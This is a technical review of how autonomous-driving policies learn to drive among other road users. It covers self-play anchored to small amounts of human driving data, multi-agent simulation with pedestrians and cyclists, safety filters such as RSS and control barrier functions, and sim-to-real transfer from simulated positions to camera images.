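Rushing is a milder example. Earlier work, including *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025), typically rewarded each vehicle for reaching its goal and then removed it from the scene. In the 2026 paper, a vehicle received 1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second. Vehicles trained by self-play alone finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for those that also learned from human driving. The discounted reward for arriving is 0.99³⁸, or 0.68, after 38 steps and 0.53 after 64. If a crash gives −1 at the step when the vehicle would have arrived, the faster trip has the higher expected reward as long as it adds less than about an 11% chance of crashing.

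One remedy is to add more terms to the reward until the policy drives like a person. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, Gigaflow needed nine such terms, each tuned separately, in addition to its random variations. They tried a small amount of human data instead.

### Half an hour of human driving

Their method has two stages. In the first, a network learns by imitation from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving by Waymo's human drivers. The team then freezes this network, which they call the anchor, and trains a separate policy by self-play. The self-play training adds a penalty for differing from the anchor:

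0.075 × Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a)/π(a))

Here τ(a) is the probability the anchor gives to action a in the current situation, π(a) is the probability the policy gives it, and the sum runs over all actions. The sum is 0 when the two give every action the same probability. If there were only two actions, and the anchor braked with probability 0.9 while the policy braked with probability 0.1, the sum would be about 1.76. The policy can still act differently from the anchor if the reward for doing so is high enough.

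The anchor does not have to drive well. Trained on half an hour of data, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of the test scenes, while the self-play policy trained with it succeeded in 97%.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested each policy in 10,000 Waymo scenes it had not trained on, with all other road users repeating their recorded movements. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. For comparison, they tested SMART, a large model that learns by imitation alone.

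| Human driving used | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: left the road | Self-play: reached goal cleanly | SMART: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% | not applicable |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | not given | not given | not given | 1.6% |

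Adding half an hour of human driving data cut the policy's at-fault collisions by two thirds and made the remaining ones milder. The share of collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%. But the share of scenes in which the car left the road more than doubled, and the overall success rate hardly changed. The change is probably still worthwhile on a public road, since a car that touches the edge of the road usually does less harm than one that hits another vehicle.

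The size of the gain is a little uncertain. An appendix puts the at-fault rate of self-play without human data at 0.5% to 1% for the largest training set, where the main results give 2.1%, and the paper does not reconcile the two. A harder test on the 200 scenes where the most paths crossed supports a real but smaller gain. It also shows how the rate depends on the number of recorded scenes that supplied the road layouts, starting positions and goals for training. These are the at-fault collision rates in that test:

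| Scenes used in training | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% | not given |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% | not given |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% | not given |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.1% |

Variety of scenes mattered far more than human driving data. Going from 10 scenes to 10,000 cut the rate by a factor of about 11, while half an hour of human driving data cut it by a fifth to a half. The claim that 30 minutes of data is enough needs qualifying, because the 50,000 scenes come from 125 hours of Waymo recordings. Training used only the maps, starting points and end points from those recordings, which are much easier to collect than good demonstrations but still come from real traffic.

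Test results also depend on how the other cars behave. A policy that counts on others to give way does badly among replayed cars. When Cornelisse and colleagues replaced these with cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which do slow for a vehicle ahead, half an hour of human data helped less. With 50,000 scenes the rate fell only from 3.8% to 2.8%, and with 10,000 it rose from 3.2% to 3.5%. Real drivers are somewhere in between, since they usually brake but not always in time.

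They also trained policies directly against replayed traffic, without self-play. In the replay test on ordinary scenes, these policies had at-fault rates of 0.2% to 0.3%, lower than any self-play policy. Their rates rose to between 0.8% and 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves, so driving well against recordings does not guarantee driving well among vehicles that react.

### Anchoring to a larger model

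Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) had tried a similar idea in *SPACER* with much more human data. Their reference was a large model that had already learned to predict human driving from the full Waymo dataset. At each step the policy earned extra reward for actions to which the reference model gave a high probability, and lost reward when its action probabilities differed overall from the reference model's. The policy had only about 65,000 adjustable weights and ran about ten times as fast as the large models it learned from.

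They measured realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the spread of simulated behaviour matches what the recorded road users did. Plain self-play scored 0.710, their policy 0.741, and the best imitation model 0.766. Their policy also stayed closer to the recorded paths, with an average error of 4.1 m compared with 12.7 m for plain self-play, but its collision rate was only slightly lower, at 3.6% against 3.8%. More realistic driving doesn't necessarily mean fewer collisions. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, SMART had the highest realism score and the most collisions among the policies that trained on more than half an hour of data.

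In the main experiments of *SPACER*, pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements during training. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reference model and how much from exposure to recorded people.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and scripted hazards

Gigaflow simulated a pedestrian as a very small vehicle that steered like a car. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of road user its own way of moving and its own reward. Simulated pedestrians can turn on the spot and stop, and earn more reward for using pavements and crossings, though they sometimes jaywalk. Cyclists prefer the edge of the lane. A vehicle's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian. Pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles all learn together from scratch, without human demonstrations.

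The team at Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, tested the resulting policy on InterPlan, a benchmark that alters nuPlan scenes to include construction zones, accident sites, jaywalkers and other situations that are rare in recordings. To see what the learned pedestrians and cyclists contributed, they also trained a policy among scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system from the same company that does better than either policy.

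| Policy | InterPlan, 80 scenes | InterPlan, 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | 70.87 | 71.31 |
| SHRED | 67.50 | 70.14 |
| SHRED, vehicles only | 54.19 | 66.65 |
| Best rule-based planner (SPDM) | 63.66 | not given |

The gap between the two versions of SHRED suggests that pedestrians and cyclists should be trained as well, but TerraZero's scores, which the main comparison in *SHRED* leaves out, weaken that conclusion. The TerraZero policy in the table learned to control only vehicles. Its pedestrians followed varied scripts, crossing alone, in packs or in opposing streams, and stepping out between junctions. Wu and colleagues also added crashed cars, construction zones with cones and workers, parked buses, and scripted drivers with cautious or assertive habits. Scripted pedestrians may be as useful for training as learned ones if they are varied enough, but the two systems differ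 in other ways, so the comparison cannot settle this.

TerraZero takes its road layouts from real maps and penalises rule violations during training, including running red lights and stop signs. Like SHRED, it uses no human demonstrations. On val14, TerraZero scored 94.19, just ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8, and avoided at-fault collisions in 99.0% of scenes. On InterPlan it did worst on progress along the route, so its remaining failures are mostly from driving too slowly or getting stuck. InterPlan uses the same scoring as val14, so none of these results measure whether it obeys red lights.

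TerraZero, trained without any human driving data, scored 0.740 on realism for vehicles, practically the same as the 0.741 of the policy in *SPACER*. For pedestrians and cyclists, it scored 0.688 against 0.729 for the *SPACER* policy. Human data seems to add more for these groups, whose behaviour is harder to capture in a reward.

### Scale, rules or human data

The evidence for training more comes from Gigaflow. Its policy needed a hundred times as much experience to master difficult merges as to drive forward without crashing, and it almost never ran a red light. Sisask and colleagues' transformer had less than one hundredth of Gigaflow's simulated driving time, so some of its failures may come only from too little training. The researchers name longer training and larger networks as one of two ways forward.

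Their own results cast some doubt on this. Their other network, a simpler design close to Gigaflow's, trained on 630 years of driving, 11 times as much as the transformer, but it collided more often and left the road much more often. In early experiments, larger networks made little difference. Cornelisse and colleagues also found that, without an anchor, a self-play policy got better at its own way of driving, but its choices moved steadily further from human ones for as long as training continued.

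Scale also cannot supply a rule that the reward leaves out. If stopping at a crosswalk earns no reward, another trillion training steps will not teach the policy to stop, unless stopping prevents collisions. More training could even make the policy better at detouring around the red-light line. Gigaflow also did not rely on scale alone, since its designers chose the reward terms, the range of driving styles and the proportion of erratic drivers.

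Explicit rules work best where a violation is easy to define. Sisask and colleagues suggest a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which would make the detour pointless. Yielding is harder to define, and they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way at a stop line, because the answer depends on what the other driver would have done. Human data has the most to offer here, and they suggest combining it with self-play. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that right-of-way conventions may not emerge in SHRED, and see a small amount of human data as a possible complement.

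No published test yet shows that the combination works for yielding. Cornelisse and colleagues report from their videos that anchored policies keep longer following distances, cut in less and yield at intersections, but they did not count how often this happened. Testing policies with and without an anchor on Tartu's 63 stop-line scenes and 64 crosswalk scenes would be an easy way to find out. Every policy in these studies also received the exact positions of the vehicles around it, and extending self-play to cameras is a separate problem. Sisask and colleagues think they must add hidden objects and detection errors to their simulator before a policy can drive in Tartu.

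## Adding a separate check against collisions

Scripted traffic and self-play both change the policy itself. An engineer can instead leave a trained policy unchanged and add a second program that checks each command before it reaches the car, blocking or correcting any that could lead to a collision. This is attractive for a policy trained on empty roads, because the policy can already follow a lane and the second program would handle collision avoidance.

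Researchers call this program a safety filter, or sometimes a shield or supervisor. The least intrusive versions do nothing until a crash is close, and then brake. More intrusive ones forbid particular manoeuvres or adjust any command that takes the car too near a limit. In the most intrusive, a conventional planner chooses the path and the learned policy only guides that choice.

### Emergency braking

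An emergency brake needs only the distance to the nearest object ahead and the speed at which the car is closing on it. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the time to collision, and the car brakes fully when this falls below a threshold. A hand-written braking rule more than halved the collision rates of Roach and PlanRL in Lim and colleagues' tests, but it also left PlanRL stuck more often.

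Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, describe a system called CLRE that includes a more gradual version. A forward radar measures the distance d to the closest approaching object. The car may then go no faster than the speed v from which it could stop 2 m short of that object, allowing 0.4 seconds to react and braking at 4 m/s²:

0.4v + v²/(2 × 4) = d − 2

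An object 20 m ahead limits the car to about 10.5 m/s, and one 10 m ahead to about 6.6 m/s. The car brakes lightly when slightly over the limit and harder as the excess grows. It also brakes fully if the time to collision stays too short for several updates in a row. On 36 simulated routes, there were 16 collisions without this layer and 10 with it. With the layer, the car got equally far along its routes and braked more smoothly.

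The radar works independently of the learned planner, so it can respond to an object that the planner fails to recognise. But the system uses only radar returns from a corridor ahead of the car, so it may react late to a cyclist coming from the side. Braking also cannot get the car around a parked van.

### Vetoing manoeuvres

A rule-based veto acts earlier, before the car starts something dangerous. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, trained a policy by reinforcement learning on a simulated three-lane highway. Once a second, it chose to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. After training, they added rules that could overrule it. For every action except a lane change, a program calculated a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead,

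2(v − v_lead)/d_max

where v is the car's speed, v_lead is the speed of the vehicle ahead and d_max is the hardest braking the car can manage. If the gap was too short, the car braked as hard as it could until it matched the other vehicle's speed. It could change lanes only if the gap to the new vehicle ahead was long enough and the vehicle behind in the new lane was not travelling faster.

The researchers tested the policy with and without the rules, in sets of 100 simulated 60-second runs. "Imperfect" drivers are simulated drivers with some random error.

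| Slow traffic's speed | Other drivers | Collisions without rules | Collisions with rules | Average speed without rules | Average speed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | perfect | 2% | 0% | 20.71 m/s | 20.62 m/s |
| 18 m/s | imperfect | 3% | 0% | 20.09 m/s | 20.08 m/s |
| 16 m/s | perfect | 2% | 0% | 20.04 m/s | 19.87 m/s |
| 16 m/s | imperfect | 4% | 0% | 19.87 m/s | 19.81 m/s |

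The rules reduced the car's speed by less than 1%. They also prevented every collision when Makantasis and colleagues added errors of up to 10% to the measured positions, vehicle types the policy had not trained with, and rain. In total, the car completed 1,100 runs without a collision, but these covered only about 18 hours of driving, so the true rate could still be as high as one collision every six hours. Without the rules, the policy crashed about once every 36 minutes, even though a simpler mask already blocked lane changes that would have caused an immediate crash.

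The rules assume that vehicles on a highway never stop suddenly. When two vehicles travel at the same speed, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, so a car 3 m behind a lorry would satisfy it when both are travelling at 100 km/h.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, drops this assumption. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They assume that the car in front may brake hard at any moment, and that the car behind takes time to respond and may even be accelerating until it does. The smallest safe distance between them is then

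d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the car in front, ρ is the response time, a is the most the car behind may accelerate during that time, b is the least it must brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the car in front is assumed to brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The car behind covers 7.9 m and reaches 16.5 m/s before it responds, then covers another 34.0 m while braking. The car in front needs 14.1 m to stop. The safe distance is 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 28 m, which is 1.9 seconds of driving at 15 m/s. Most of this distance comes from assuming that the car in front can brake twice as hard as the one behind has to. If both brake at 8 m/s², 11 m is enough.

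When the gap becomes too short, the car behind has to make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. It may carry on for at most the response time, then has to brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe.

This prevents rear-end collisions because two cars must get too close before they can touch. Every period of being too close begins when the gap is only just safe, and by the definition of the safe distance, a proper response that starts then will avoid contact. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of this for cars following one another in a lane, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

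In heavier traffic, the car works out the limit that each nearby vehicle places on its acceleration and obeys the strictest one. Other RSS rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, emphasises that the rules are conditions to check rather than a way to drive, so an engineer can in principle apply them to any policy. If the assumptions behind the rules hold, a car that follows them will not cause a crash, though it may still be involved in one.

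### Changing a command as little as possible

A veto throws away the policy's command. A filter built on a control barrier function can instead correct the command by the smallest amount that keeps the car safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h of the car's situation x that is positive when the situation is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The situation changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. Then h is a control barrier function if, in every situation, the car has commands available for which

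sup_u [∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)] ≥ −α(h(x))

The left-hand side is the highest rate of change of h that any available command can achieve (∇h is the gradient of h). On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If every command the car carries out satisfies the inequality, its safety margin can shrink quickly while it is large, must shrink more slowly as it runs out, and cannot shrink at all at the boundary. The car therefore never leaves the safe set. The filter chooses the command that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the policy's:

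minimise ½|u − u_policy|²

Commands that are already safe pass through unchanged.

For following another car, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car in front, v is the following car's speed and τ is the minimum time gap. The rate of change of h is v_lead − v − τu, where u is now the following car's acceleration. With α(h) = 0.5h, the inequality becomes

u ≤ (v_lead − v + 0.5h)/τ

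Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is behind one travelling at 10 m/s, and τ is 1.8 s. When the gap is 40 m, the policy may still accelerate at up to 0.8 m/s². At 30 m it has to brake at at least 1.9 m/s², and at 27 m, where h is zero, at least 2.8 m/s².

The method can fail when the car cannot brake hard enough. In the same example, if the object 27 m ahead is stationary, the formula requires braking at 8.3 m/s², which a car on a wet road may be unable to do. No available command would then satisfy the inequality, so h would not be a valid control barrier function.

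Ames and colleagues suggest building h from an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve. Here h is the smallest safety margin the car would reach if it started the manoeuvre now and continued it, so a positive value means the manoeuvre would still keep the car safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three families of filters that rely on such a backup manoeuvre.

Every filter has to look ahead in some way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything has visibly gone wrong. They compute their shield in advance by solving a game in which the environment moves and the car replies. The shield allows only actions after which the car can stay safe whatever the environment does next. This requires a model of the environment, but a coarse one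 is enough if it errs on the side of caution.

Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield either before the policy, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. The lane-change mask on the simulated highway came before the policy, and the added rules came after it. A shield can also operate during training, so that a policy learns by trial and error without making dangerous errors.

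Evans (2023), in *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, added a separate check to a one-tenth-scale race car. A supervisor program stored a list of states from which the car could stay on the track, and replaced any command that would take the car outside that list. In simulation, the supervisor prevented crashes even when the car's commands were random. On the physical car, at constant speed, a policy learned to drive around a track in about 800 steps without a crash, whereas ordinary training in a simulator took 30,000. The supervisor intervened less as the policy learned, because the reward penalised interventions.

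### A learned policy that guides a planner

A filter normally leaves the driving to the policy. Alternatively, a planner can drive the car by repeatedly searching for the best short sequence of commands, subject to limits on what the car can do and how close it may come to others. Such a planner handles distances well but can fail to find a gap in dense traffic, which is known as the freezing robot problem.

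Achin Agarwal's 2020 master's thesis at Delft, *Safe Navigation in Dense Traffic Scenarios using Reinforcement Learning as Global Guidance*, combined a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a planner. The policy chose only a target speed, and the planner turned it into steering and acceleration. The planner's collision limits were off during training, so that the policy could learn which speeds led to crashes, and on during the tests.

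The main test was a merge into slow traffic where the gaps were too small to enter unless another driver gave way. Each simulated driver had a hidden level of willingness to give way. The table shows the percentage of 400 attempts that had each outcome, first with a mixture of drivers and then with mostly unwilling ones.

| Controller | Mixed: merged | Mixed: collided | Mixed: timed out | Unwilling: merged | Unwilling: collided | Unwilling: timed out |
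|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 80% | 2% | 18% | 20.25% | 5.75% | 74% |
| Planner alone | 37.75% | 30% | 32.25% | 9.25% | 54.25% | 36.5% |
| Policy guiding planner | 81% | 0% | 19% | 35.25% | 0.25% | 64.5% |

Among unwilling drivers, the policy with the added check collided once in 400 attempts, compared with 23 times for the policy alone. It still failed to merge in almost two thirds of the attempts, although waiting may often have been the right choice.

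The planner had explicit limits against collisions but still collided in more than half of its attempts. Agarwal attributes this to its fixed target speed of 3 m/s and its failure to account for how other drivers would react. A limit on the distance to another car's predicted position helps only if the prediction is right. The collision figure may be inflated, since the thesis mentions attempts that ended because the planner found no possible path, but the table has no column for them.

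In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) predict how other drivers would respond to each action the planner might take. In closed-loop simulations, their planner was safer and more efficient than planners that fix their predictions before choosing a path.

Evans did the reverse, using a conventional program to follow the track and a learned policy to deal with obstacles. The conventional program steered a small simulated car along a reference line. When the track had eight obstacles that were not on the program's map, the car covered less than 40% of a lap on average. Evans then trained three designs that used a laser scanner to detect the obstacles.

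| Design | Laps completed | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy steers alone | 79% | 23.6 s |
| Learned policy steers, and also receives the path follower's command | 76% | 24.3 s |
| Learned policy adds a correction to the path follower's command | 76% | 22.5 s |

The correcting policy drove fastest and most smoothly, and mostly did not change the steering when no obstacle was near, but it did not complete more laps. The figures average nine training runs for each design, after Evans dropped the worst of ten. They therefore overstate the performance of the first two designs, each of which had one run that failed to learn.

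None of the three had a component that could block a dangerous command, and Evans suggests adding one. The supervisor from the earlier experiment would not have been enough, because it relied on a map of the track that did not include these obstacles. Folkers and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing obstacles into the grid that their policy received.

### Correcting a finished plan

CLRE, whose radar layer appears above, combines several of these ideas without changing the learned planner. In the main test, the planner was VAD, which predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. CLRE searches for better paths from several starting points, such as braking, speeding up or moving sideways. It scores paths higher for making progress and staying close to VAD's plan, and lower for coming near other road users. A separate check then rejects any path on which the car's outline would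 come within 5 cm of another road user's predicted outline. CLRE follows the highest-scoring path that remains.

Hu and colleagues tested the collision check on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a set of difficult scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Collisions fell from 117 to 97. The car also drove further, so the collision rate fell proportionally more, from 8.19 to 5.62 per kilometre. Average route completion rose from 56% to 72%. This is a real improvement for a method that needs no training, but the car still hit something about every 180 m.

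They also removed parts of the system one at a time and ran each version on the first 36 routes:

| Version | Collisions | Collisions per km | Average route completion | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 3.18 | 75% | 22 |
| No reward for progress | 2 | 0.79 | 58% | 15 |
| No test of predicted outlines | 17 | 5.40 | 74% | 20 |
| No radar and braking layer | 16 | 4.98 | 76% | 22 |

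The version with no reward for progress was by far the safest but also the least useful. Its average speed fell from 2.4 to 1.6 m/s and it finished seven fewer routes. Hu and colleagues warn that a stalled car may never reach the place where the scenario's danger arises, so even the lower rate per kilometre may overstate its safety. When they applied CLRE to another planner, DriveTransformer, on 11 routes, collisions fell from 20 to 5, but route completion also fell, from 85% to 71%.

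By contrast, the outline test and the radar layer reduced collisions with almost no loss of progress. The counts are small, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

### When the guarantees fail

The proofs behind these methods are sound, but they apply only to a model of the road. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists what a filter needs in practice, any of which can be missing: up-to-date estimates of the situation with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the car can carry out, and a fallback if the calculation fails.

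A filter cannot keep the car away from an object it has not detected. This matters most when the filter uses the same perception system as the policy, as CLRE's outline test does. In *Fail2Drive*, one policy drove into unfamiliar objects that were plainly visible in its laser scans, and a filter relying on the same detector would not have prevented the collisions. Late information causes a similar problem. VAD and CLRE together need about 0.23 seconds for each decision on the researchers' computer, and a car at 15 m/s travels about 3.5 m in that time. The simulator pauses during the calculation, but on a real road the car and the traffic around it would keep moving.

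Wrong assumptions about how others move are harder to avoid. In the RSS example, suppose the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the car behind is exactly at its safe distance and does no more than the rules require, it hits the other car at about 17 km/h. Assuming harder braking makes the rule safer but lengthens the gap. At the extreme, the car must treat every vehicle in front as already stationary, which requires a gap of 42 m at 15 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow under that assumption. They want regulators to set the assumed values.

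Hu and colleagues found the same trade-off with predictions. CLRE checks its paths only against the most likely movement of each road user. When they also checked the paths against every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments at which no path passed the check rose from 11% to 23%.

Sometimes no safe action is left. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway with other vehicles close on all sides, which can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. They argue that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park, which is why RSS is about who causes a crash. This is a reasonable standard for judging a design, but passengers can still be hurt in crashes that others cause. A filter also needs a good fallback for these situations, and CLRE's is weak. When no path passes the test, the car follows the centre of its route at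 its current speed, and only the radar layer can slow it down.

### Fewer cases to get right

The main reply to these objections is that a filter has a much easier job than a driver, because it only has to recognise dangerous commands. It does not have to find the route, drive comfortably or judge when to overtake. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the work of building a shield depends on the safety rule and a coarse model of the surroundings, not on everything else the policy has to handle. Engineers can also retrain the policy without proving the filter correct again.

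This is a good argument for adding a filter, but how reliable the filter must be depends on how often the policy needs it. Americans drive about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. To match that figure, the filter can fail only once in 829,000 interventions if the policy gets into danger every kilometre, or once in 829 if it gets into danger every 1,000 km. A filter can take over some of the rare emergencies that Liu and Feng found hard to learn from, but it is a poor substitute for learning to drive among other road users. This calculation also holds only if the filter is no more likely to fail when the policy does, which is untrue if both depend on the same detector.

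None of these experiments combined a filter with a policy trained only on empty roads and tested the two together in traffic. A car driven this way would probably stop behind the parked van and stay there, because the filter would keep it from driving on and the policy would never have learned to go around.

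## From simulated objects to cameras and real cars

Most of the policies that learned to drive among other road users read the exact position and speed of each one from a simulator. A real car has to estimate these from camera images and laser or radar returns. It must detect other road users, track them, and predict where they will go. Policies trained in simulation perform worse when they drive a real car. Researchers call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap, and obstacles widen it considerably.

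### Late and uncertain information

On an empty road, the gap between simulation and real driving is fairly small. The lane markings are nearly always in view, and a small error in one image hardly matters because the policy can correct it using the next. But a pedestrian may be visible for only a second or two, and a car that fails to detect them for half that time may have too little room to stop.

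Even a pedestrian in plain view is hard to measure. Suppose a detector places them with a typical error of 20 cm, and the car estimates their speed from two positions measured a time Δt apart. The typical error in the speed is then

√2 × 0.2 m / Δt

With images a tenth of a second apart, the speed error is 2.8 m/s, about twice walking speed, so the car cannot distinguish a person who is standing still from one who is stepping out. With positions one second apart, the error falls to 0.28 m/s, but the estimate is an average over the past second, so it understates the speed of somebody who has just started to move. Tracking programs do better by combining many measurements, but they still have this trade-off, which a simulator avoids by supplying the true speed.

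Parked vehicles cause a different problem because they hide people. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 10 m to stop if its brakes take half a second to act and then slow it at 6 m/s². If a child steps out from behind a van 8 m ahead, the car is still moving at about 17 km/h when it reaches them, however well the policy reacts. At 20 km/h it would have stopped in 5.4 m. The car therefore has to slow down before anybody is visible. A policy that receives the positions of hidden people never has to learn this, because it knows the child is behind the van and can brake in time.

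### Early policies that could only steer

Some of the first policies to move from a simulator to a real vehicle avoided these problems by training without traffic. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA on streets with no moving cars or pedestrians. They then tested ten versions on a full-size car, in more than 400 drives over nine routes totaling about 2.5 km. The routes were open to other vehicles and pedestrians.

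The policies had no way to deal with obstacles or other road users. They controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed constant at between 15 and 30 km/h. A second network labelled each part of the camera image as road, road marking or everything else, so a pedestrian and a wall had the same label, although the policy also received the original image. A safety driver took over in any situation that looked risky, which the researchers had expected to be unavoidable. They scored each policy by the share of the distance it drove without help. A takeover for an oncoming car lowered that share as much as one for drifting out of the lane, so the score is not evidence of how well a policy avoided obstacles.

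The trial did show that, among policies that drove reasonably well, the score in simulation was a poor guide to the score on the road. The policy trained with the least variety in weather and image quality drove worst in the real car. Policies trained only on maps with double road markings did not respond to single ones. On one training route, the car was rewarded for following a line that cut across a kerb, and the real car then drove over the kerb too.

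Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, worked with a small two-wheeled robot in a model town. They trained it in a simulator to follow a lane using one camera, and varied the lighting, textures and handling so that the policy would not depend on any one setting. On a real track, the policy stayed on the road for an average of 54 seconds out of 60, compared with 45 seconds for a policy trained without the variations. The test covered only lane-following, and the paper describes no other vehicle on the track.

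Kalapos and colleagues also trained two policies to follow a slower robot at a safe distance, but tested them only in simulation. The better one lasted an average of 52 seconds out of 60, and they conclude that neither could follow the lane reliably with another robot present. The policy they ran on the real track would have fared worse, because it chose only how sharply to turn and always drove as fast as the turn allowed.

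### Gigapixel: from exact positions to camera images

A newer approach trains one policy on exact positions, then uses it to train another that receives only images. Gigapixel, a system by Rowe and colleagues, does this in three stages.

In the first stage, a small teacher network learned by self-play from exact positions, as in Gigaflow. It trained for 25 billion steps, or about 240 years of driving, on streets from nuPlan's recordings. A vehicle that crashed, left the road or ran a red light stopped where it was, which gave the others practice with stationary obstacles.

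The second stage trains a student on images from four simulated cameras. The images are crude, with plain boxes for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, flat strips for lane lines, and small spheres for traffic lights. One graphics processor can produce about 50,000 such images a second, roughly 1,000 times as many as the photorealistic simulator HUGSIM. The student gradually takes over control of all the vehicles in a scene. In each situation it reaches, the simulator copies the scene, the teacher drives on in the copy for four seconds, and the student learns to predict the teacher's path. As with Roach's student, the training data therefore includes the student's own mistakes. In a test with a small network, reinforcement learning directly from the images needed about 3,000 times as many steps to reach the same score.

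In the third stage, the student learns to interpret real photographs. Rowe and colleagues paired about 100,000 real camera recordings with box-world drawings of the same moments. They kept one copy of the student unchanged and showed it the drawings. A second copy saw the photographs, and training adjusted only its perception network to minimise

difference between the two planned paths + ‖E_real − E_sim‖²

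where E_real and E_sim are the lists of numbers that the perception networks pass to the part that plans the path. The planning part stayed frozen, so the driving learned in simulation remained intact. Both choices mattered. Without the second term, the score on HUGSIM fell from 33.2 to 18.5, and when training could also change the planning part, it fell to 15.8.

HUGSIM reconstructs real streets from recordings so that a policy can drive through them and see realistic images. It scores driving from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of the route completed by a measure of safety and comfort, which is zero at any moment when the car is colliding or off the road. Other road users become more adversarial as the difficulty level rises. Rowe and colleagues tested two designs, one that outputs a single path and one that proposes 64 paths and picks the best.

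| Design | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | imitating human drivers | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| Single path | imitating the teacher's own driving | 45.2 | 22.7 | 10.9 | 4.9 | 18.6 |
| Single path | student drives one car, teacher corrects | 61.8 | 32.0 | 15.1 | 24.3 | 30.1 |
| Single path | student drives every car, teacher corrects | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
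| 64 paths | imitating human drivers | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| 64 paths | the same, plus simulated recoveries | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
| 64 paths | student drives every car, teacher corrects | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

For the single-path design, most of the gain came from letting the student make mistakes and having the teacher correct them, which raised the overall score from 18.6 to 30.1. Letting the student drive every car added another 3.1 points, with gains on the easy and medium levels but none on the two levels where the other road users were most hostile.

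The 64-path design gained less, leading imitation of human drivers by 2.8 points overall. An imitation policy trained with extra simulated examples of recovering from errors almost matches it. The lead also depends on how many scenes each level contains, since an unweighted average of the four levels gives 40.0 for the self-play policy and 39.8 for the imitation policy.

The imitation policy was clearly better on the extreme level. Rowe and colleagues found that it tended to drive fast and so escaped road users that were trying to hit it, while the self-play policy gave way and got stuck. Across all the scenes, collision speeds averaged 5.27 m/s for the imitation policy and 1.95 m/s for the self-play policy. This supports their view that the imitation policy drove less safely, but they do not report how often either policy collided.

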